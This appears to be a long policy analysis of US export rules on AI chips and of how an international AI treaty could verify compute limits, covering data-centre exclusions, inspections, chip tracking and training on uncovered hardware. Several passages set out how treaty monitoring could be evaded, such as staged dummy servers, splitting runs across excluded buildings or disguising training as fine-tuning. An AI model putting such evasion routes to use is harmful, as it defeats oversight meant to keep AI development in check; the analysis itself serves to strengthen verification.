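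An official could work out aggregate TPP from these entries. If an American cloud company receives 4,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s in Malaysia, the reports add up to about 99 million TPP. Together with other buyers' licence applications, these reports could give BIS a fairly complete record of covered chips that enter the five countries legally. The record would leave out H20s and exempt gaming cards, because suppliers need neither a licence nor the exemption to ship them. It would cover only deliveries, so BIS would need later reports or inspections to find any chips that had since moved.

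### Excluding recommender systems by use

The rule contains one exemption based on use rather than chip type. A data centre can provide more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company without triggering the licence requirement if the company uses it only for a commercial recommender system, meaning a program "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Under this exemption, a Chinese video company could use 5,000 H100s in Europe to choose which clip each viewer sees next, but not to write captions or generate clips, because the exemption excludes any system that produces new text, images, audio, video or software.

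Classifying chips could not have produced this result, because companies run recommender systems on the same accelerators that train language models. An H100 that ranks videos during the day could be used for a chatbot at night. The word "exclusively" forbids this mixed use but provides no way to detect it.

To use the exemption, the supplier files an online report with BIS. According to Katten, the report must give the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. The law firms mention no requirement for computer logs, power readings or inspections. BIS would mostly rely on what the customer told the data centre and the data centre told the supplier, though a false statement could expose them to penalties.

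Some systems will be hard to classify. Engineers increasingly build recommenders with the same kinds of neural network as language models. A company might also adapt a general language model and use it only to rank posts, even though its developer did not design it exclusively for that. It is also unclear what counts when a customer runs both recommenders and other systems. Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s for recommendations and 400 for a chatbot. Holland & Knight describe an exemption for computing power that serves only recommender systems, which would leave 6.3 million TPP to count. As WilmerHale describes the exemption, the data centre must provide power only for such systems, so all 1,400 chips might count, for a total of 22.2 million.

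Katten has found another conflict, between the rule and BIS's introduction to it. According to the introduction, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence, while the exemption itself has no such end date. Regulatory text normally outweighs an introduction, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

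### Whether BIS may regulate remote access

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

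BIS can reasonably defend the licence requirement when a supplier ships new hardware, because the requirement then applies to a physical export, and BIS has long restricted exports because of what the recipient will do with them. It can also defend the requirement when an operator later changes who uses its chips, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 counts a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer.

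The demand that existing data centres obtain a licence is harder to defend. If an operator rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company before November and continues on the same terms, it has shipped nothing, and neither the user nor the use has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may matter more than the legal argument, because an operator that cannot buy new Nvidia chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

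BIS's interpretation of the 2023 control has drawn the most criticism. BIS says that "for an entity" always covered a restricted company that was the main remote user, and that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access. BIS's support for a new law makes its interpretation less convincing. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice would have had little reason to think it was breaking the rules.

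Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. The rule would be hard to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts BIS's export decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Congress could remove much of the doubt about future cases by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate acts first.

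## Leaving data centres out of monitoring because of the chips they hold

Measuring a country's AI computing power requires first deciding which data centres to inspect. The world has tens of thousands, and most run payment systems, patient records, email and websites on ordinary servers. Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI therefore try to exclude most data centres from monitoring at the start. If a hospital can show that its machine room holds no AI accelerators, inspectors have no reason to put cameras there or read its logs.

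*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was not secretly training a model above an agreed size. In the paper's method, inspectors locate the AI chips, exclude the facilities that could not support a large training run, and check what the remaining facilities are doing. They can exclude a data centre because it has the wrong type of chip or too few of the right type. Excluding facilities is mainly meant to save inspectors money and avoid burdening people who are very unlikely to cause harm.

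Excluding data centres matters because the checks on the remaining sites are intrusive. Inspectors might re-run part of a site's declared work in another data centre that both governments trust, which would require the owner to hand over code. Even cameras would show a bank's or an army's equipment to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring military data centres could create security risks. They also advise governments against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder.

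Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 0.1 megawatts (MW), of which 335 to 1,325 were above 10 MW (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Pilz and Heim thought the figure for large sites was probably too low, because they lacked data on many companies' private data centres and on sites in China.

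The share of data centres with AI accelerators is even less certain. Scher and Thiergart call it "only a small fraction" without giving a number, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate it. Any estimate would depend on how many accelerators a site must have to count, since far more data centres hold ten than a thousand. The share has probably grown since 2024, as operators have added AI servers to existing buildings.

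### Which chips the proposals count

Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria in the US export controls "for the sake of simplicity". They say these criteria would let inspectors exclude most CPUs and most GPUs that are not meant for data centres. This directly supports excluding data centres by export class, but the support is provisional, because they leave a full analysis of which chips should count to later work and say the definition should be flexible. They write that it would cause "major problems" for verification if developers learned to pool gaming GPUs for a large training run.

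The export criteria would already give odd results if a treaty used them. Inspectors would exclude a building with 10,000 H20s, but unless the treaty exempted CPUs, they might have to keep a hospital on their list because its database servers use Intel's Xeon 6980P, which has a TPP of about 6,700.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Their draft agreement would also require states to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. They use BIS's TPP formula to compare chips but not the thresholds in 3A090. They think no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips, so they add up the capacity of the whole cluster instead.

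The draft sets the limit at a total TPP of 253,184 or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s have. A cluster that exceeds either number counts. The memory limit makes a large difference for some of the chips that Nvidia designed around the export rules:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Under 3A090 | Chips needed to exceed the draft's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 (the draft's figure) | 80 | covered | 17 |
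| B200 | about 36,000 | 180 | covered | 8 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 | covered | 38 |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 | not covered | 41 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | not covered | 14 |

On TPP alone, it would take 107 H20s to exceed the limit.

The draft still needs a definition of an AI chip, because its limit applies to "any set of AI chips". It defines these as chips "designed primarily for AI computations", adds that other hardware may count if owners can effectively repurpose it, and leaves the exact wording to an annex. That wording would determine how many data centres inspectors could ignore. If the annex included server CPUs with matrix circuits, a bank with 19 servers, each containing two Xeon 6980Ps, would exceed the limit. If it left out all CPUs, the bank could have thousands of these servers without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore does not support excluding data centres by the export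 class of their chips, but the annex would have to define some other class before inspectors could exclude ordinary data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, consider only AI accelerators and leave to further research whether anyone could break an agreement using consumer GPUs and CPUs. They are fairly optimistic about monitoring chips that inspectors have already found, even if a treaty's limit on computing power falls. But they say this depends partly on leaving out older and general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security features. They assume that inspectors can ignore these chips and do not test the assumption.

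Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the measures in eight proposals, including those by Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024), Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) and Ben Harack and colleagues (2025). All three propose on-site inspectors, a registry of chip locations, satellite surveillance and protection for whistleblowers. According to the comparison, none of the three sets a limit on computing power. The comparison does not cover how the proposals define an AI chip, so it is not evidence that they would leave data centres out of monitoring based on the export class of their chips.

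Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement builds on the export controls and is meant to control who gets chips. States could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI, and each chip would have a unique identity in a registry. The registry would help inspectors decide which buildings to visit, but they could not learn anything about an individual building from its country's right to import chips.

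### When size is enough

Inspectors could exclude some data centres without knowing what chips they hold, because a site cannot run more accelerators than it can power. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100. If a treaty covered only sites with at least 10,000 H100s, inspectors could rule out every data centre below about 10 megawatts (MW) from its power supply alone. On Pilz and Heim's estimates, between 1% and 13% of the data centres above 0.1 MW would be left to check.

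The limits in actual proposals are much lower. Besides the draft agreement, Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025), both of which would require licences above a certain processing speed:

| Proposal | Oversight starts at | H100s at 16 bits | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 kW |
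| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations a second | about 100 | 0.1 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ operations a second | about 1,000 | 1 MW |

A limit of 16 H100s corresponds to a power supply of 16 kW, about what a data centre the size of a large cupboard would need. Almost no data centre could be excluded for having less power than that, so nearly all exclusions would have to be based on the type of chip, which inspectors cannot determine from outside.

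A higher limit would make it easier to exclude data centres but would weaken the treaty. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a state divides a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They think a government determined to cheat could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to drop to about 1,100 after two years.

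Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By their calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. They admit that the limit would be hard to enforce. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

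### Evidence that a site has no accelerators

An owner who wants a data centre left out of monitoring has to prove that it holds none of the chips the monitoring is meant to cover. The evidence would probably start with the owner's declaration, which inspectors could check against sales records, the site's power and cooling, and what they see on a visit.

The draft agreement requires each state to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It lists only clusters above the limit, so a hospital without one would not appear. A signed statement that a site holds no accelerators would be a more useful basis for excluding it than its absence from the register, because inspectors could treat a false statement as a breach in itself.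 But an honest owner can also be wrong, because many data-centre companies rent out locked space and do not know exactly what their tenants have installed.

Sales and import records are better at disproving a data centre's claim about which chips it holds than at confirming it. If a manufacturer's records show that 5,000 accelerators went to an address, the owner has to account for them, but a lack of records is much weaker evidence that no chips are there. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and a few big distributors to many small resellers around the world, and they consider it unfeasible to follow every chip. BIS's records show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, not how many are in a building today, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory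 logs. Chips made in China may not appear in any record an inspector can obtain.

Cloud companies keep detailed records of which customers use which chips. Ansari points out that each set of records covers only one cloud company and leaves out organisations that run their own machines. Militaries, hospitals and banks often run their own, so the records are weakest for some of the sites with the strongest case for exclusion.

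A visit gives better evidence, but inspectors can rarely open every server. Suppose a 20 MW site has 2,000 racks (the cabinets that hold servers) and 60 of them contain accelerators. If inspectors open *n* racks chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one of the 60 is about:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This comes to 78% for 50 racks and 95% for 100, so a modest sample would probably expose a large hidden installation. If only one rack contains accelerators, a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to open 1,900 racks to be 95% sure. One rack is enough to exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100s, because a single server with eight B200s has a TPP of about 288,000. Sampling therefore suits a treaty with a high limit, but under the draft's limit inspectors would have to search almost the whole building.

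Inspectors also have to recognise what they find. A machine that looks ordinary from the front may contain several plug-in H100 cards. The owner's equipment list would show inspectors where to look, but only if the owner filled it in honestly.

Inspectors can use power and cooling to narrow the search. A rack of ordinary servers often uses around 10 kW, four eight-chip H100 servers use about 40 kW, and Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips use roughly 120 kW and need liquid cooling. If the wiring and cooling in a hall can support only 10 kW per rack, inspectors can rule out the Blackwell racks but not H100s, because the owner could put one air-cooled H100 server in each rack.

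Total electricity use is less informative. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as AI training. He reports that training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kW. That is less than 1% of the load of a 20 MW site, so ordinary changes in demand could easily hide it.

### Checks that could be ready in a year

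Avellar and Grunewald looked for ways to check exported chips that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put in place in about a year. They cover where the chips are, who has them and what the owners use them for. The ratings are their own judgement of how reliably each check would expose a violation, and nobody has tested them systematically:

| Check | Rated effectiveness | What it can establish | Main weakness |
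|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | high | Which chips are in a building | Cost; staged equipment |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | high | Whether the owner can still produce a particular chip | Needs a registry of chips |
| Location by response time | high | Roughly where a working chip is | No answer from a chip that is offline |
| Fixed cameras or a guided video tour | medium | What equipment is in view | Faked video |
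| Checks on customers' identity, and audits of those checks | medium | Who owns or controls the buyer | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of cloud companies | medium | How much computing each customer received | Customers who use several companies |
| Shipping documents | low | Where an exporter sent a chip | Forgery; resale |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | low | Whether the stated purpose is plausible | Front companies |

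In a recall, the most unusual of these, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so this may be less disruptive than it sounds. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is developing a version of this method for its Blackwell chips.

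On-site inspection gets a high rating even though inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones were gone, and one man posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and look for signs of tampering.

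These methods were designed to show that chips are where the owner says they are. An owner who wants an exclusion claims that a building holds no accelerators, and has a reason to make AI servers look like ordinary ones. An inspector would have to find out what is inside a server, because a disguised AI server would still pass a check that it works.

Location checks can still support an exclusion indirectly. If inspectors confirm that every known accelerator in a country is at a monitored site, the remaining sites probably have none of those chips. Response times alone can't confirm this, because they may show that a chip is in the right country but not whether it is in a monitored building or an excluded one across town. A recall doesn't show this either, because the owner could send the chip from either building. Inspectors would have to count the chips at the monitored sites in person.

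Avellar and Grunewald described audits of cloud companies as preparation for possible limits on rented computing power. BIS has since introduced such a limit, at 12 million aggregate TPP, so the audits are now more useful.

### Accelerators that nobody has located

Confirming the location of every known chip would be a huge task. Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only roughly 3 million, or about 15% of the total.

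The gap between the two percentages is less alarming than it looks, because Epoch AI searched only for very large facilities and used only public sources, such as permits, company documents and satellite images. If all the chips it located have known owners, nearly 13 million others belong to known companies but are in buildings it has not identified. A government could order companies in its territory to say where their chips are.

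The 4.5 million chips without a traced owner are a bigger problem. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China in general and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, though that figure is a guess. Companies too small for Epoch AI to follow may be using most of the missing chips for ordinary work. But if owners put 2,000 in each building, a million chips would fit in 500 data centres, which is few compared with the thousands that inspectors would want to exclude.

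Satellites would find few of these sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment, often cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. But with 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four below that size.

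Scher and Thiergart analyse how to tell a data centre from other buildings, and they doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. If the chips are in a data centre that inspectors have already excluded, its cooling equipment and steady power use will not look suspicious, however large it is.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once made a similar mistake with nuclear sites. Avellar and Grunewald recall that its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began combining inspections with other information about a country's nuclear capabilities. For AI chips, this would mean comparing the number of accelerators a country has made and imported with the number at its monitored sites. If 50,000 are missing, inspectors should reconsider their exclusions, even if every excluded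 site passed its last inspection.

### Mixed sites and refits

An exclusion can be correct on the day of the inspection and wrong a month later. Suppose inspectors visit a 20 MW data centre, find only web servers and exclude it. A tenant then replaces a tenth of the equipment with accelerators:

20 MW × 10% = 2 MW

2,000 kW ÷ 1 kW per H100 = 2,000 H100s

That is 125 times the draft agreement's limit. An H100 needs closer to 1.7 kW when its share of the rest of the server and the cooling is included, but the tenant could still run about 1,200 of them. The site's electricity bill might not change, since the new machines would use the power that the old ones used.

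At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,200 to 2,000 H100s would take about three to five weeks to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training runs. A tenant could finish the run between the register's 90-day updates. The chips would probably still be there at the next inspection, but by then the tenant would have the model and could have copied it elsewhere.

Data centre operators commonly replace servers every four to six years, while the building, power supply and cooling last much longer. Newer chips also do more with the same electricity. A server with eight B200s uses about 14 kW and matches the computing power of 18 H100s, which would need about 23 kW in their own servers. New servers could therefore make a site capable of a banned training run without a larger power connection, even if inspectors had excluded the site because it had too little power for one.

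Many sites will hold AI chips alongside other hardware from the start. A hospital may keep a few accelerators to analyse scans, and a bank may rent space in the same building as an AI company. The draft agreement counts all the chips in one place together, even if they are not connected. If ten tenants in a building each have four H100s, the building has 40 and exceeds the limit, although each tenant is well below it.

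Under the draft, states should avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as other computers, but Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that operators often do this and that separating them might cause more problems than it prevents. They also suggest that owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to larger data centres and use them remotely. The hospital would then be easy to exclude from monitoring, but it would have to send its scans to a data centre owned by someone else.

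Inspectors could instead exclude part of a site. They might put cameras at the entrance to the hall with the accelerators and leave the bank's hall unmonitored, after checking that it had none. This would protect the bank's privacy better than monitoring the whole building, but inspectors would have to revisit both halls, because someone could carry a server from one to the other in a few minutes.

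An exclusion would therefore need an expiry date, and changes such as a new tenant, a larger power connection or new liquid cooling should end it early. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, so inspectors would learn of a planned delivery to an excluded site if the sender obeyed the rule. To find chips that were never registered, inspectors would have to rely on further visits, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

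## How much AI work uncovered hardware can do

Inspectors who exclude data centres by chip type will leave some AI computing unwatched. The amount depends on how many uncovered chips it takes to replace covered ones, what work the chips do, and how many uncovered chips an owner can get.

### Matching 1,000 H100s

A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. An owner could match that with about 3,300 gaming cards just under the 4,800 threshold, about 6,600 data-centre chips just under 2,400, or about 7,900 of Nvidia's V100s. The V100, released in 2017, was Nvidia's main AI accelerator before the A100. It performs 125 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. Its die measures 815 mm², so its performance density is about 2.5, low enough to keep it outside 3A090.

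The number of chips changes with the measure:

| Chip | To match TPP | To match 16-bit training speed | To match memory bandwidth | Rated power of the training fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 MW |
| RTX 5090 D | 3,300 | 6,700 | 1,900 | 3.8 MW |
| H20 | 6,700 | 6,700 | 840 | 2.7 MW |
| V100 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 3,700 | 2.4 MW |

The 5090 D gaming card loses its advantage over the H20 in training because Nvidia halves the card's 16-bit speed, as it does the 4090's, when the running total is kept in 32 bits. The 5090 D then performs about 148 trillion operations a second, the same as the H20. The higher threshold for gaming cards therefore lets through less training power than the official scores suggest.

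Peak speed also doesn't measure memory size or link speed. In ordinary training, each weight takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips store adjustments and running averages as well as the weight itself. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 GB, which takes 14 H100s, 12 H20s, or 35 cards with 32 GB each. Cards that hold smaller pieces have to exchange results more often, and gaming cards have the slowest links. A 5090 D exchanges data with its server at about 128 GB/s, a V100 has links of 300 GB/s, and the H20 has the H100's 900 GB/s. Of the three uncovered chips, the H20 is the easiest to substitute for an H100.

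### Reaching 10²⁵ operations

At 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁵ operations:

10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 25.3 million seconds = 292 days

The best evidence of the speed that uncovered chips achieve comes from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) reports the cost of training the company's Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion weights that uses 28.8 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so a trillion tokens require about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. The team put the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan on its fastest device, which rents for 27.5 yuan an hour, and 5.08 million yuan on weaker hardware.

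One of the weaker devices costs 5.64 yuan an hour, performs 147 trillion operations a second and has 96 GB of memory, which closely matches the H20. If the cheaper estimate refers to this device, it ran at about 36% of its peak, compared with 21% for the fastest one. It is plausible that the weaker device ran closer to its peak, since a chip with less arithmetic capacity is easier to keep busy. But the estimate might refer to the team's most plentiful device, which has a TPP of 5,920 and would be covered. In that case, the device ran at only 18% of its peak.

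At 36% of peak, 6,700 H20s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 325 days, only a month later than the H100s. They would use about 16 million more kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.6 million at 10 cents each. The chips themselves would cost about $80 million at the price the Institute for Progress used, so the extra electricity would not deter a government or a large company.

The same 6,700 H20s would take very different times to train these models:

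| Model | Approximate training operations | Time on 6,700 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-Plus | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 7 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 weeks |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| Largest models of 2025 | up to 6 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The DeepSeek figure assumes 14.8 trillion tokens and the 37 billion weights that V3 uses for each one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which puts the largest training runs over the internet at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, a thousand times fewer than for models such as xAI's Grok 4. Frontier training runs have probably grown since, because Epoch AI found that they were growing about fivefold a year.

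A training run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.3 million H20s to finish in 100 days, as many as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered in early 2025. The chips alone would draw about 520 megawatts, so inspectors could find the site without knowing what type of chip it held. A smaller site would be harder to notice, but one with 6,700 H20s could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in under four months. A treaty that copied the 3A090 definition would exclude that site from monitoring.

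### Training across slow links

An owner could also spread the chips over many buildings, or volunteers could pool their own. Groups of chips that train copies of the same model normally share their adjustments after every step. Epoch AI calculates that doing this over a typical home connection would stretch the training of DeepSeek-V3 to 5,000 years. Several methods reduce this traffic. With DiLoCo, each group trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, with only a small loss in quality. Groups can also shorten the numbers they send, or send only the largest adjustments.

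In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight B200s. The groups computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s, which were computing 82.1% of the time.

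Both runs used covered chips, and each participant had a server's worth of them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on weaker hardware. The company Pluralis Research split Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, into seven consecutive parts so that no card had to hold all of it. Each card compressed its results about a hundredfold before passing them to the next part. Cards that held the same part averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps while they kept training. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 volunteer machines took part, about 60 at a time, alongside 44 of Pluralis's own.

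At its best, the whole system ran at 24.2% of its peak speed. The five parts that included volunteers' machines reached 19% to 22%, while the two run entirely by Pluralis reached 36% and 39%. Some of the difference comes from spare capacity that Pluralis kept in case volunteers left. By the paper's measure, tokens processed per unit of peak speed, the run was 63% as efficient as ordinary training on H100s. All the machines together had the peak speed of only about 40 H100s, and 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak could have done the same work in less than a day.

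Avraham and colleagues describe the volunteers' hardware as mostly consumer GPUs, but every model they list is covered. The RTX 4090, RTX 5090, L40S, RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 all have a TPP above 4,800. The other recent experiments have the same limitation to different degrees:

| Training run | Weights | Chips | Status under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 112 H100s | covered |
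| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | at least 160 B200s at full participation | covered |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | five models of gaming, workstation and server card | covered |
| SPES | 2 billion | 16 L40S cards | covered |
| Ling-Plus | 290 billion | five types of accelerator | three covered, two apparently not |

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes SPES, a training method in which each card trains only part of the model. Its results were comparable to those of centralized training. Ant's two slower devices have TPPs of 1,920 and about 2,350, so they would fall outside 3A090 if their dies are large enough to keep their performance density below 3.2.

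None of these runs proves that uncovered chips are enough on their own, but the Pluralis run comes close because some of its cards have similar versions that the rule doesn't cover. The RTX 4090 D's TPP is 11% lower than the 4090's, and the 5090 D's is 29% lower than the 5090's. Both D models meet the run's memory requirement of 24 GB, and the method doesn't depend on the extra speed of the covered cards.

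The number of participants is a bigger obstacle. If 6,700 RTX 5090 Ds also reached 24.2% of peak, they would need about 480 days for 10²⁵ operations. But Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight under DiLoCo has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations for the same result. Pluralis uses a different method, so its losses may differ, but nobody has tried it with thousands of cards. An owner who put the cards in one building with a fast network would avoid most of this loss.

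Large companies are also learning to link distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such runs from community projects on the internet. A company's sites would be full of covered accelerators, so a definition based on chip type would identify them. But linking sites weakens rules that exclude buildings with too few chips.

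### Mixing old and new hardware

Owners can also combine covered and uncovered chips. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the slowest, which discourages mixing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that removes this wait by merging results from whichever groups of chips are ready. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, 16 independent groups did useful work 86% of the available time, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink and regrow around failures. The simulation assumed chips of equal speed, so it measures resistance to breakdowns, not the effect of adding slower chips.

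*HeterMoE* (2025) trains models on a mix of newer and older GPUs, giving each type the parts of each layer that it handles well. Replacing half of the newer GPUs with older ones reduced training speed by 5% on average.

*MoE-DisCo* (2026) proposes dividing the work by time instead. Cheap chips train separate pieces of the model without communicating, and expensive chips then join the pieces in a short final stage. Under a treaty, most of the training could take place in excluded buildings, and inspectors at the monitored site would see only a short job that might look like routine fine-tuning of an existing model. They would have to ask where the starting weights came from.

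### Inference and reinforcement learning

Uncovered chips are much better suited to inference, where memory often limits speed. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight H20s has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold them, while a server with eight H100s has only 640 GB. When serving a few users at a time, about 840 H20s can generate text as fast as 1,000 H100s, so a definition that covers the H100 but not the H20 leaves out the faster chip for this work.

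Inference also needs no fast connection between servers, because each server can answer different users. An owner could spread 840 H20s across 105 ordinary-looking server rooms, eight to a room, and lose almost no inference capacity. If a treaty aims to limit how many copies of a dangerous model people can run, exempting buildings whose chips fall outside the 3A090 definition would leave a serious gap.

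Reinforcement learning combines inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task, with training, in which its weights are adjusted. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped train a model with 32 billion weights this way. The machines that generated the attempts did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights, and they could use a version of the model a few steps out of date.

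A developer that divided a job for 1,000 H100s in the same proportion would need 200 H100s to adjust the weights and the equivalent of 800 to generate text. Between about 670 and 5,300 uncovered H20s could generate the text, depending on whether memory or arithmetic limits them. Sending new weights for a 32-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight takes about 43 minutes over a 200-megabit-per-second connection, which is slow, but the text sent back is small. An oversight rule that counted only covered chips would include a fifth of the project's computing power.

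Adapting a finished model takes less computing still. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) continued training existing models on low-end GPUs over slow connections of about 200 megabits a second. Compression made training more than 40 times faster than sending everything in full over the same connections, with no loss of quality on the tasks they tried. This speedup does not mean that the GPUs matched a data centre.

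### How much uncovered hardware exists

Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That figure leaves out gaming cards. Reliable counts of consumer GPUs are hard to find, let alone of those in data centres, so only a rough estimate is possible. Manufacturers ship something like 35 million desktop graphics cards a year, and popular models such as the RTX 4060 have a TPP of about 1,000. On those assumptions, the cards of the last three years add up to:

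105 million × 1,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 6.6 million H100-equivalents

The total would be roughly half as large for 16-bit training. Most of these cards have only 8 to 16 GB of memory and belong to people who use them at home for games.

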